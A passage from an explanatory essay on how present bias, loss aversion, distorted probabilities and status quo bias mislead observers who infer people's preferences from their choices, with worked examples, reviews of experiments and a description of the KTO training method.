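An observer who assumes exponential discounting sees some members go home and infers that exercise, including its benefits, is worth −1. People who disliked exercise would not pay to do it, so the observer must explain the purchases by assuming that a membership is pleasant in itself, with a reward of +1. The observer reaches the same conclusion with every constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the possible plans have these values.

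| Plan | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Go home at once | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and go home | −1 | 1 |

A system that acted on the inferred reward would sign Dana up and leave her at home, the worst of the three plans by her real rewards. It would also be confident, because the inferred reward reproduces both percentages exactly.

If the observer knows that the fee is a cost of 1, no reward function fits the members' choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer would infer from the purchases that exercising is worth about 2.2 to a member, and from the members who go home that it is worth −1. The observer must attribute the mismatch to some extra source of error, but it is at least a sign that the model of the human is wrong.

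Sophisticated people give no such warning. They mostly go home at once, as people who dislike exercise do, so an observer who knows the fee can explain this with a constant discount factor and a low value for exercise. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) notes that naive and sophisticated people may make the same poor choice for different reasons, so a single choice may not show whether a person is naive or sophisticated.

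Offering a commitment device can reveal a sophisticated person's present bias. At the start, Dana values the full plan at +1, so she would pay any extra fee below 1 for a contract that forced her to exercise. Someone who simply dislikes exercise would refuse. According to Abbring and colleagues, economists have taken demand for such devices as evidence of sophisticated present bias, but they knew of no one who had yet formally built it into methods that infer rewards from a sequence of choices. They suggest doing so as a more promising approach than the one they tested. It would not detect present bias in naive people, who see no need to bind themselves.

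### Inferring a weakness for donuts

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's preferences and present bias together. In their example, a small town has two identical donut shops, one near Alice's starting point and the other on the direct route to a vegetarian café. Alice passes the turning for the nearer shop, heads for the café and eats at the second donut shop. This makes no sense for someone who discounts exponentially, whichever food she prefers. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted to eat at the café, she should have kept walking.

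Alice's walk makes sense if she is naive. Suppose the nearer donut shop is 5 steps away, the second is 6 and the café is 8. A donut is worth 4 to her, and k = 1. At the start, the nearest donut counts as 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, so she sets out for the café only if a meal there is worth more than 6. At the door of the second shop, the donut counts in full, but the café is still two steps away and a meal there counts as a third of its value, so she gives in if the meal is worth less than 12. An observer who knows all this can conclude from a single walk that the meal is worth between 6 and 12 to her, which is more than the donut she ate.

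Another walker, Beth, is sophisticated. She knows she would stop at the second donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. If the detour is 10 steps long, she takes it when the meal is worth between about 7.3 and 12. Below that range she goes straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she takes the direct route because she knows she won't stop. Someone with a constant discount factor would have no reason to take the detour unless they enjoyed the walk.

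Evans and colleagues wrote these planners as short computer programs. Each candidate explanation of a person's walks combined a value for each place to eat with a value of k, an amount of noise, the person's beliefs about which places were open, and whether the person was naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. They used Bayes' rule to give each combination a probability based on the observed walks. They also split each meal's reward into an immediate part and a part that arrives one step later, which lets the model represent especially tempting food.

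According to the model, Alice's walk meant that she was either naive or extremely erratic. If she was naive, the café had to be better than the donut shop, but not by too much. Beth's walk had more explanations. When there was also a closed noodle shop, she might have been avoiding temptation or walking to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

The same model produced the 0.59 probability of a preference for the café after two donut meals and one café meal. That figure depends on prior assumptions. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability, because the donuts and detours then needed a systematic explanation.

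### Human judges

Evans and colleagues compared these answers with the judgements of ordinary people, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check them against. They assumed that people are good at reading each other's motives in everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café, then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a simple preference for donuts or a long walk. Because the earlier walks had already indicated the preference to them, this experiment mainly tested whether people recognise present bias.

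The second experiment left out the earlier walks and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. Many now thought Alice did not know about the nearer donut shop or liked the farther one better. People and the model agreed on the top three explanations for each walk, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and plain preferences. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, so it is a less likely explanation when nothing else is known about her.

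In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks behind the 0.59 figure, and 27 of them (54%) thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the model's 59%, but it is weak evidence for the model, because 50 coin tosses would give at least 27 heads about a third of the time. The result is better evidence that the judges didn't just assume people prefer what they choose most often, since nearly all of them would then have said donuts.

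The experiments show that the model's inferences about temptation are similar to people's. They don't show that these inferences are correct, because both could be wrong in the same way and still match.

### When the right human model is not enough

Evans and colleagues considered a limited set of rewards, while Skalse and Abate placed no prior limits on the reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that, even with unlimited data and a correct model of a hyperbolic discounter, an observer may be unable to find the best consistent policy, meaning the one that is best under exponential discounting.

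*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that when people discount exponentially and the discount factor is known, their choices determine the reward up to potential shaping, which doesn't affect how policies rank. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, but a different kind of shaping leaves these discounters' behaviour unchanged. It cancels out under hyperbolic discounting but generally not under exponential discounting.

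Dana's gym shows how this happens. Suppose the observer knows that she is naive, k = 1 and β = 1. Her behaviour gives only two facts about three unknown rewards. Buying seems worth 1 more than going home, and then exercising seems worth 1 less. Each row below fits both facts exactly.

| Buying | Exercising | Later benefits | Value of exercising once a member, at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
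| −1 | −16 | 30 | 11 |
| −3.5 | −31 | 60 | 23 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The top row is the true case. In the bottom row, Dana likes having a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it. A system designed to help her act consistently should get her to the gym in the first two cases and leave her alone in the third. Observing her for longer in this setting would not show which case is real.

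The correct model is still an improvement. The exponential observer ruled out the true rewards, while this observer keeps them among the candidates and can be uncertain about which is right. If this observer also learns that the membership has a cost of 1, only the top row remains, whereas the exponential observer had no explanation left once it learned the same fact.

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that the person chooses as in the Boltzmann model, adapted to a naive, sophisticated or resolute planner, and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The broadest theorem covers almost every such environment, because it requires only that the person's actions affect at least one of the situations they reach. In those environments, every possible true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The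 theorem does not apply if the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 for Dana. Another theorem covers that case, but only for some environments.

These theorems, like the earlier ones on a wrong discount factor, allow any reward function, so prior knowledge of the rewards can again limit the harm.

The same ambiguity arises when measuring the bias from ordinary behaviour. Abbring and colleagues proved that, for any present-bias factor and discount factor an observer assumes, some reward function exactly reproduces a sophisticated person's choices. An observer who wrongly assumes no present bias therefore can't discover the error from those choices without already knowing something about the rewards.

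An observer can learn more by knowing of a circumstance that changes what a choice leads to later but not how it feels now. With two such facts, the observer can usually narrow the present-bias factor and the discount factor down to a few possible pairs. In simulations with limited data, however, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product of the two factors well but not each factor separately. A present-bias factor of 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.76, and so does a present-bias factor of 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.8. The weights differ only at longer delays, and for a reward two steps away they are 0.72 and 0.61. The first person mostly has a bias and the second is mostly just impatient, so an observer who confuses them may try to correct a preference that the second person really holds.

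### Gym contracts in New England

Real gym members behave much like naive Dana. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At the two larger clubs, people could pay $12 a visit, buy ten visits for $100, or take a contract with no charge per visit. The monthly contract cost up to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year.

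Over their first six months, 866 monthly gym members who paid full price spent an average of about $75 a month and visited 4.4 times a month. They paid $17.27 per visit when they could have paid $10, and 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Over their whole membership, people who joined on a monthly contract spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than they would have spent paying per visit.

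Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, which cost them $187, although a letter was enough to cancel. People on the monthly contract were 17% more likely than those on the annual one to still be members after a year, even though they had paid extra for the option to leave at any time.

DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, either about future self-control, as in naive present bias, or about how efficiently people will manage their time. A sophisticated person might instead choose a flat fee to make each visit free and so easier to face, but this doesn't explain the months of paying after the last visit, only the price per visit. Forgetting to cancel explains those months, though not the original choice of contract. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

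A small survey supports overconfidence. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health-club users in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, compared with an average of 4.17 in the club records. The comparison is rough because the survey respondents and the club members in the records were different people on opposite coasts. When the researchers asked the survey respondents to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 chose the ten-visit pass.

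Someone who pays $80 a month when a single visit costs $10 should expect to go at least eight times. As DellaVigna and Malmendier point out, an observer who saw only the contracts and assumed accurate expectations would wrongly conclude that these monthly members exercise at least twice a week. If the observer saw only the attendance, they would conclude that the members have little interest in exercise. The observer needs both records to notice the conflict, and even then cannot tell from them alone whether a member lacks self-control or is merely bad at predicting a busy month.

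### How strong present bias is

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the ambiguity because researchers choose the rewards and their timing. Many of these experiments estimate the present-bias factor directly.

In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated an average present-bias factor of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

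Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, looked only at experiments in which people divide a reward between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. Their overall average, from 220 estimates in 28 articles, was about 0.95. The average was 0.98 for money, which was not statistically distinguishable from no bias, and 0.88 for tedious work. A bachelor's thesis, *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. Their plain average is 0.919, and corrections for selective reporting raise it to between 0.95 and 0.99.

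Experiments that use money probably underestimate present bias, because people don't consume a payment when they receive it. Someone with savings can buy lunch today whether the payment comes today or next week. But present bias doesn't always differ clearly between money and other rewards. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports a strong bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high-school students. Its measures also predicted the students' drinking and academic performance.

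Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, an earlier version of their work, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) found present bias in 57% of the individual estimates for money, no significant bias in 36%, and a bias towards the future in the other 7%. An observer who applied the average to everyone would correct some people for a bias they don't have.

If an observer knows the other rewards, a present bias of average strength causes an error of degree. Suppose Dana's present-bias factor is 0.75 and she doesn't otherwise discount. If exercising takes an effort of 16, she does it only when the later benefits exceed 16 ÷ 0.75 = 21.3. An observer who ignores the bias and sees her go home concludes that the benefits are below 16, an upper limit that is a quarter too low. If the benefits are 30, she exercises, and the observer correctly ranks exercising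 above going home. The original gym example needed a much stronger bias, one that halves the weight of the benefits in a single step. With the average present bias for money, the cut-off is 17.1 and the error hardly matters.

But even a modest bias can do a lot of harm when the same close decision comes up every day. Suppose the effort of a daily walk lowers Dana's utility by 4 and the later benefits raise it by 5. At a present-bias factor of 0.75, she values those benefits at 3.75, so she never goes. Each missed walk leaves her only 1 worse off, but a year of them leaves her 365 worse off. As with the smoker, an observer who allows only for random mistakes would conclude from her constant refusals that she really prefers not to walk.

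### The plan or the later choice

The analysis so far has treated some of Dana's preferences as real and others as mistakes. She wants to exercise at the start but no longer wants to when she is at the gym. Skalse and Abate observe that when preferences change over time, there is no clear sense in which one policy is better than another. They leave open how to compare policies in this case, but a system meant to help Dana needs a way to do so.

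Evans and colleagues try to infer how much each outcome is worth before any discounting, without favouring the person's preferences at the time of planning or the time of choice. Abbring and colleagues describe a conflict between a person's long-run preferences and the present-biased preferences of their future selves. This framing is standard in economics and tends to favour the plan.

The main reason to trust the plan is that Dana makes it when both the effort and the benefits lie in the future, so neither gains extra weight just for being immediate. Under beta-delta discounting, she would make the same plan a day, a month or a year ahead, and would change her mind only at the gym door. Some people also pay to hold themselves to their plans, while few would pay to make sure they give in.

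A defender of the later choice can answer that the planner doesn't have to do the exercise. People can easily underrate how unpleasant something will be when it is far off, while the person at the gym door knows how tired she is. Paying for commitment shows how strongly the earlier Dana disagrees with her later self, but not which of them is right, since the earlier Dana signs the contract.

A hyperbolic discounter may not have a single earlier plan to respect. Suppose a donut is worth 4, a café meal that comes five steps later is worth 6, and k = 1. Fifteen steps before the donut, the meal has the higher discounted value (0.29 against 0.25), but five steps before, the donut does (0.67 against 0.55). Anyone who sides with the earlier plan has to say how much earlier, and that choice determines whether they conclude that the person prefers the donut or the meal.

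Ignoring discounting avoids that choice but can overrule the person at every moment. If the benefits of exercise were 24 instead of 30, Dana would value the full plan at −1 − 8 + 8 = −1 from the start, so she would neither plan to exercise nor do it. Yet the undiscounted total is −1 − 16 + 24 = 7, so a system that used this total would still push her to exercise. That might be good for her, but a broken plan would be much stronger evidence that she wants it.

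People may also change their minds for reasons other than present bias. DellaVigna and Malmendier's model allows for this by assuming that people don't know when they join how easy or hard attending will be for them. A member who stops going after a knee injury has learned something, so the later choice is the better guide to what they prefer. We can't tell from one missed session whether the cause was present bias or new information. Over many people, though, bad luck should roughly balance good luck if their forecasts are accurate. Members forecast 9.5 visits on average but made only 4.17, which suggests that most of the gap was not bad luck.

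The two sides disagree about whether to book Dana a trainer or cancel her membership, and deciding between them may require general rules about which choices count. Both agree that she should not pay for a gym she never visits. The earlier Dana values that outcome at −1, below both alternatives, and the later Dana gains nothing from the fee. But when left alone, Dana keeps paying and never goes, and the exponential observer would have a system arrange the same outcome for her.

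## Loss aversion and distorted probabilities

Dana's choices depended on when she made them, but choices can also depend on whether an outcome feels like a gain or a loss, and on how likely it feels. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes both effects. An observer who ignores them will still rank guaranteed outcomes correctly, but can make serious mistakes when the person faces a risk.

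### Gains, losses and the reference point

Eli would be equally happy with a particular guitar or $150. Someone offers him a coin flip in which he gets the guitar on heads and pays $100 on tails. On average the flip is worth $25 to him (0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100), but he turns it down.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, the level that separates what feels like a gain from what feels like a loss. It is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected to have. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the standard formula:

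- a gain of x counts as x^α
- a loss of x counts as −λ × x^β

The loss-aversion coefficient λ sets how much more losses count than gains. When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. If Eli has α = β = 1 and λ = 2, a coin flip to win $150 or lose $100 feels like 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, so he refuses.

An observer without a reference point counts the $100 loss as 100 and concludes that the guitar is worth less than 100 to Eli. If Eli could then choose between the guitar and $120 as a gift, a system acting on that estimate would take the money and leave him 30 worse off. The error grows with λ, because the observer's upper limit for the guitar's value is too low by that factor. With λ = 1.2, Eli would have accepted the flip.

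Ordinary risk aversion comes from the declining value of extra money, and it can make someone prefer a certain $45 to a half chance of $100, although neither option involves a loss. Loss aversion, by contrast, is a sudden change in slope at the reference point. If we add $100 to every outcome of Eli's choice, he chooses between a certain $100 and a flip that gives him either the guitar and $100 or nothing. The flip feels like 125, so he takes it. The added $100 would barely affect the choice of someone who cared only about total wealth. In an investment experiment, *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997) found that people took more risk once the experimenters raised all the payoffs enough to remove the losses.

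The two attitudes can even be opposite. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin flip to win $10 or lose $12, and 60% accepted it. Yet only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90. Many therefore accepted a possible loss in a bet that loses money on average, but refused a bet with no possible loss that was worth more on average than the certain payment. Among undergraduates the figures were 28% and 49%.

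### Distorted chances

Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For a chance of a single gain, the usual formula is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0.6, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

| Actual chance | Weight | Weight ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
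| 5% | 13% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 78% | 0.83 |

Losses follow the same formula with their own value of γ. Suppose stopping at a yellow light will cost a driver a $40 late fee, while accelerating carries a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. The expected cost of the ticket is $25, but if she gives the 5% chance a weight of 13%, the risk feels like losing $65, so she stops. An observer who assumes she weights the chance at 5% infers that a ticket is at least as bad for her as losing 40 ÷ 0.05 = $800.

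That estimate correctly predicts her choice at this light because the two errors cancel. But if the chance of a ticket were 50%, a system relying on the estimate would pay up to $400 to avoid a risk that costs her $250 on average. The error also grows without limit as the chance shrinks. If she would pay $7.70 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of the ticket, the observer would put the ticket's cost at $7,700. Choices about rare events are therefore poor evidence of how much someone fears or wants something.

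### When a distorted value keeps the ranking

When a person makes one choice between guaranteed outcomes, any distortion that always counts a better outcome as better preserves their ranking. Chan and colleagues' prospect bias counts a gain r as ln(1 + r), so Nora's café meal counts as 1.95 and her donut as 1.61, and she still chooses the café when both are next door. An observer who infers values from how often she picks each one would estimate the gap at 0.34 instead of 2, but would still send her to the café.

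The ranking can change when a person adds up distorted values over time. Suppose Eli values a payment of r at ln(1 + r) and must choose between two payments of 3 and one payment of 8. He values the two payments at 2 × ln 4 = 2.77 and the single payment at ln 9 = 2.20, so he takes a total of 6 and gives up 8. The loss can be much larger, since under this formula he would also choose ten payments of 1 over a single payment of 1,000.

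The size of the error depends on the shape of the curve. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a gentler curve, in which a gain r counts as r^0.88. Under that formula, Eli would take the 8, and two equal payments would beat a single payment only if they added up to at least 91% of it.

More observation may not expose the mistake. Chan and colleagues note that planning with distorted rewards is the same as planning perfectly with a different reward function. An observer who places no limits on the rewards will infer the distorted ones, which will predict Eli's behaviour in every new situation. But a system that uses them to choose for Eli will harm him by collecting ten payments of 1 instead of 1,000. If the observer knows that the payments are money and that Eli can save it, his preference for the smaller total is at least a warning that the inferred rewards may be wrong.

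### Small bets and absurd predictions about large ones

An observer whose model has no reference point, but who knows what the prize is worth, has to explain Eli's refusals by risk aversion. The usual way is to assign each level of total wealth a value that rises more slowly as wealth grows. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation leads to absurd predictions about larger bets.

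Suppose Eli would turn down a coin flip to win $11 or lose $10, whatever his wealth. Let u be the value of the last $10 he owns.

- Since he refuses the flip, the next $11 can be worth at most u.
- The curve flattens, so the last $10 of that $11 is worth at most 10/11 of u. He would also refuse the flip if he were $11 richer, so the following $11 can be worth no more than that.
- Each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the $11 before it. Even an infinite prize is therefore worth at most u × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11u.
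- In the other direction, each further $10 lost hurts at least as much as the one before. Applying the same refusal at lower levels of wealth shows how fast the pain must grow, and a loss of $100 comes to at least 14.2u.

It follows that Eli would refuse any coin flip that could lose him $100, even for a prize of a billion dollars. Nobody can check that he would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but a much narrower range is enough for a similar result. If he would refuse it at every level from $100 below his present wealth to $2,200 above, the curve implies that he would also refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip for a million.

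The same thing happens when an observer fits a common formula to a single refusal. Suppose Eli refuses a coin flip to win $150 or lose $100, and the observer assumes that he values wealth W at −exp(−a × W). To explain the refusal, a must be at least 0.0033. With a at that minimum, the formula predicts that Eli would refuse any coin flip that could lose him more than $211, whatever the prize. Eli actually has λ = 2, so he would risk $211 for any prize above $422.

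The curve fits every small bet that Eli refused, but a system that used it to manage his money would wrongly turn down an even chance of winning a million dollars to avoid risking $300. The theorem rules out a utility curve that flattens as total wealth grows as the explanation for his refusals, though it doesn't show that loss aversion is the right one. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2 explains why he refused the $11 flip and makes sensible predictions about large bets.

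### How strong loss aversion is

For many years, researchers who needed a value for λ used 2.25, the median Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992 for 25 graduate students who answered hypothetical questions. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

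Other summaries give lower figures. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), a working version of the study, reports a median of 1.69 for the raw estimates, which is below the mean because a few very high estimates pull the mean up. It also describes an analysis in which Walasek and colleagues refitted a single model to the original data from 17 articles and found an average of 1.31. When Eli refuses to risk $100 for the guitar, a λ of 1.31 implies that the guitar is worth less than $131 to him, while a λ of 1.955 implies that it is worth less than $196. Only the second range includes the true value of $150.

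Part of the spread comes from how researchers define and estimate λ. If α and β differ, λ depends on the unit of money. For example, if α is 0.8, β is 0.9 and λ is 2 with amounts in dollars, the same choices give a λ of 1.26 with amounts in cents. About three quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues examined were based on a reference point of zero, and only 3% were based on what people expected.

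An average can also hide people who weigh gains more heavily than losses. Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for individuals in three surveys of representative American samples, using a program that chose each question based on earlier answers. They found that 57%, 47% and 55% of people were loss tolerant, meaning that their λ was below 1. Among students the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed this because they relied on students, and because many never offered bets that lose money on average, which only a loss-tolerant person would accept. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks, so the measure is related to behavior outside the survey.

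Correcting a loss-tolerant person for average loss aversion makes the inference worse. Suppose Fay has λ = 0.8 and accepts a coin flip that either gives her a prize worth $85 to her or costs her $100. An observer who ignores loss aversion infers that she values the prize at more than $100. An observer who assumes λ = 2 infers that she values it at more than $200.

### Whether the coefficient carries over

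Eli's λ measured in one setting may not hold in another. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, asked online participants to accept or reject 64 coin flips each, and varied how large the gains and losses could be. In the first experiment, the median λ changed with the range.

| | Gains up to $20 | Gains up to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses up to $20 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
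| Losses up to $40 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A laboratory version with real money gave a λ of 1.81 when gains had the wider range and 0.93 when losses did. Walasek and Stewart had predicted this from the theory of decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they remember. A $10 loss ranks halfway up a list of losses that ends at $20, and a $20 gain ranks halfway up a list of gains that ends at $40. The two therefore feel equally large, and λ is about 2.

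In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* (2020), André and de Langhe objected that the groups had judged different sets of flips. When they estimated λ only from the flips that all the groups had seen, it no longer differed between groups. A reply from Walasek and Stewart's side, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, agrees with the objection but points out that the groups still accepted those shared flips at very different rates. It remains unclear whether the range changed people's sensitivity to losses or their general willingness to gamble.

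The reply also reports a worse problem for an observer. A large set of risky choices was split at random into two halves, and each person's λ was estimated separately from each half. People who ranked in the middle on the first half could rank almost anywhere on the second. The reply concludes that estimating λ from risky choices is futile.

That conclusion does not hold for every method. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, used a longer procedure that separates the change of slope at the reference point from curvature and probability weighting. This matters because someone who gives a half chance of winning a weight of 0.5 and a half chance of losing a weight of 0.4 will be indifferent to a fair coin flip for equal stakes even with a λ of 1.25. Among 266 students, λ was between 1.25 and 1.45, and it was only slightly lower for small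 stakes than for stakes 200 times as large. The questions were hypothetical because few students would agree to risk losing hundreds of euros.

An observer should therefore treat λ as uncertain for each person and setting, with 1 well inside the plausible range. This is still better than ignoring loss aversion. An observer who thinks Eli's λ could be anything from 0.8 to 2.2 concludes, vaguely but correctly, that the guitar is worth less than $220 to him.

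### Judging risks one at a time

The effect of loss aversion on a choice also depends on how many risks a person considers together. With λ = 2, a single flip to win $150 or lose $100 feels like −25 to Eli. Two flips have a 25% chance of winning him $300, a 50% chance of winning $50 and a 25% chance of losing $200. If he considers them as a package, they feel like 75 + 25 − 100 = 0. Three flips feel like +19 and ten like +190, because wins offset losses within the package. If he judged the same ten flips one by one, they would feel like −250 in total.

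*Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) named this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation. The puzzle is that stocks have historically earned so much more than bonds that only implausibly risk-averse investors would hold bonds at all. In the paper's simulations, ordinary prospect-theory estimates accounted for the gap if investors evaluated their portfolios about once a year. An observer who ignored the yearly evaluation would infer an extreme dislike of risk from the same portfolios, and might then keep a 30-year-old's pension out of stocks.

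Experiments support the idea. In the 1997 investment study, the people who got the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. After other researchers argued that the effect appears only in artificial settings, *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* repeated a classic experiment with much larger samples and more realistic conditions, such as compound returns and longer horizons, and found the effect in every version. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) separated how often people could change their investments from how often they saw the results, which earlier studies had often mixed, and found that the first reduced risk-taking rather than the second.

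An observer who infers a person's attitude to risk from a trading app will therefore tend to find more caution than one who watches the same person make a yearly pension choice. Both records describe behaviour accurately, but if Eli cares about his total savings at retirement, the yearly choice is the better guide to how much risk he wants to take.

### Inferring attitudes to risk with the reward

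Standard IRL assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Risk-sensitive IRL infers their attitude to risk along with their rewards. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) does this with coherent risk measures, a family of formulas that runs from the plain average to the worst case. One of these formulas averages only a chosen share of the outcomes, starting from the worst. Over the worst 80%, Eli's flip for the guitar comes to (0.5 × −100 + 0.3 × 150) ÷ 0.8 = −6.25, so this formula also explains his refusal. In a test with ten people playing a simulated driving game, the method matched their driving better than a model that ignored risk, especially where a collision was possible.

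Coherent risk measures avoid Rabin's absurd predictions, because multiplying all the stakes by ten never changes the choice. But they have no reference point. Adding $100 to every outcome just adds $100 to the value they assign, so a person who followed one would still refuse the flip after the shift, whereas Eli accepts it. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines risk measures of this kind with behavioural models of how people value outcomes, and fits the parameters of a person's value function to their choices.

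A single refusal can't show which account is right, but two more questions can.

| Explanation of Eli's refusal | Guitar or $120 as a gift | Certain $100, or a flip for the guitar and $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar worth $90, no bias | takes the $120 | takes the certain $100 |
| Guitar worth $150, λ = 2 | takes the guitar | takes the flip |
| Guitar worth $150, averages the worst 80% | takes the guitar | takes the certain $100 |

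The first question involves no risk, so it reveals what the guitar is worth to Eli regardless of his attitude to losses. The second moves all the outcomes above his reference point. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) makes this approach systematic. A program asks a person to show their best policy in a series of environments, and it chooses each environment based on the earlier answers. If the person's true attitude to risk is on a finite list of candidates, the program can eventually identify it, and well-chosen questions identify it much faster than random ones. An observer who can't ask questions has to wait for suitable choices to come up.

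### Robots that expect caution

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a robot works better with people if it models them using prospect theory instead of the Boltzmann model. In the first study, 30 online participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was then the better choice on average. When one option was far better than the other, participants chose it 93% of the time.

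In the second study, 50 people chose which of two towers of cups to build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower. The typical divergence between the predicted and actual choices was about 0.27 for the Boltzmann model and 0.0002 for prospect theory.

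Those figures overstate how well prospect theory explains the choices. Kwon and colleagues tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it, and a model with several adjustable parameters can match a single percentage almost exactly. Loss aversion can't explain the result, since participants lost nothing when the tower collapsed. Overweighting small probabilities can't explain it either, because with γ = 0.6 the 20% chance of success counts as 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive. The remaining explanation is ordinary risk aversion about gains.

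The third study is better evidence. Ten people built towers with a real robot arm, and in 75% of trials they chose the stable tower. A robot that predicted the unstable tower often reached for the cup its partner wanted. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and participants rated the work as more efficient.

In all three studies the robot knew the rewards and the probabilities, so the results concern predicting people's choices rather than inferring what they want. The same caution would have done little harm to inference. An observer who inferred the unstable tower's value from a preference for the stable one would have put it below 100 points, when it was 105.

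### Prospect theory as a training method

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses prospect theory to train language models. It needs only a good or bad label for each answer, such as a user's thumbs up or down, while many other training methods need people to compare two answers to the same question. In the original experiments, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains on such comparisons. Open-source training libraries now include KTO.

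KTO scores an answer by the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give it than before training. An S-shaped curve then converts the score's distance from a reference point, which is an estimate of the average score, into a value. If the curve's scale factor is 1, raising a good answer's score from 0 to 1 above the reference point increases its value from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Good answers already far above the reference point, and bad answers already far below it, therefore have little further effect on training.

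KTO replaces λ with separate weights for good and bad answers, but developers often set these weights to compensate for having more of one label than the other. KTO assumes a value curve rather than estimating one from the people who gave the labels, so it can't correct for their loss aversion. A user whose reference point is an excellent previous answer may give a decent one a thumbs down, and KTO treats that label as a report that the answer was bad.

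## Status quo bias and default effects

People who judge outcomes against what they already have tend to keep it, and loss aversion is only one reason. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) uses the term status quo bias for a disproportionate tendency to do nothing or to stick with an earlier decision. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, whether or not they ever chose it.

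Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years. One day he ordered chicken salad, and he ate it every working day from then on. He may have changed his mind, or the diner may have run out of ham. An observer who assumed that he chose afresh each day would have been almost certain from the first 26 years that he liked ham best, and just as certain from the later lunches that he liked chicken best.

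### Why someone keeps the same health plan

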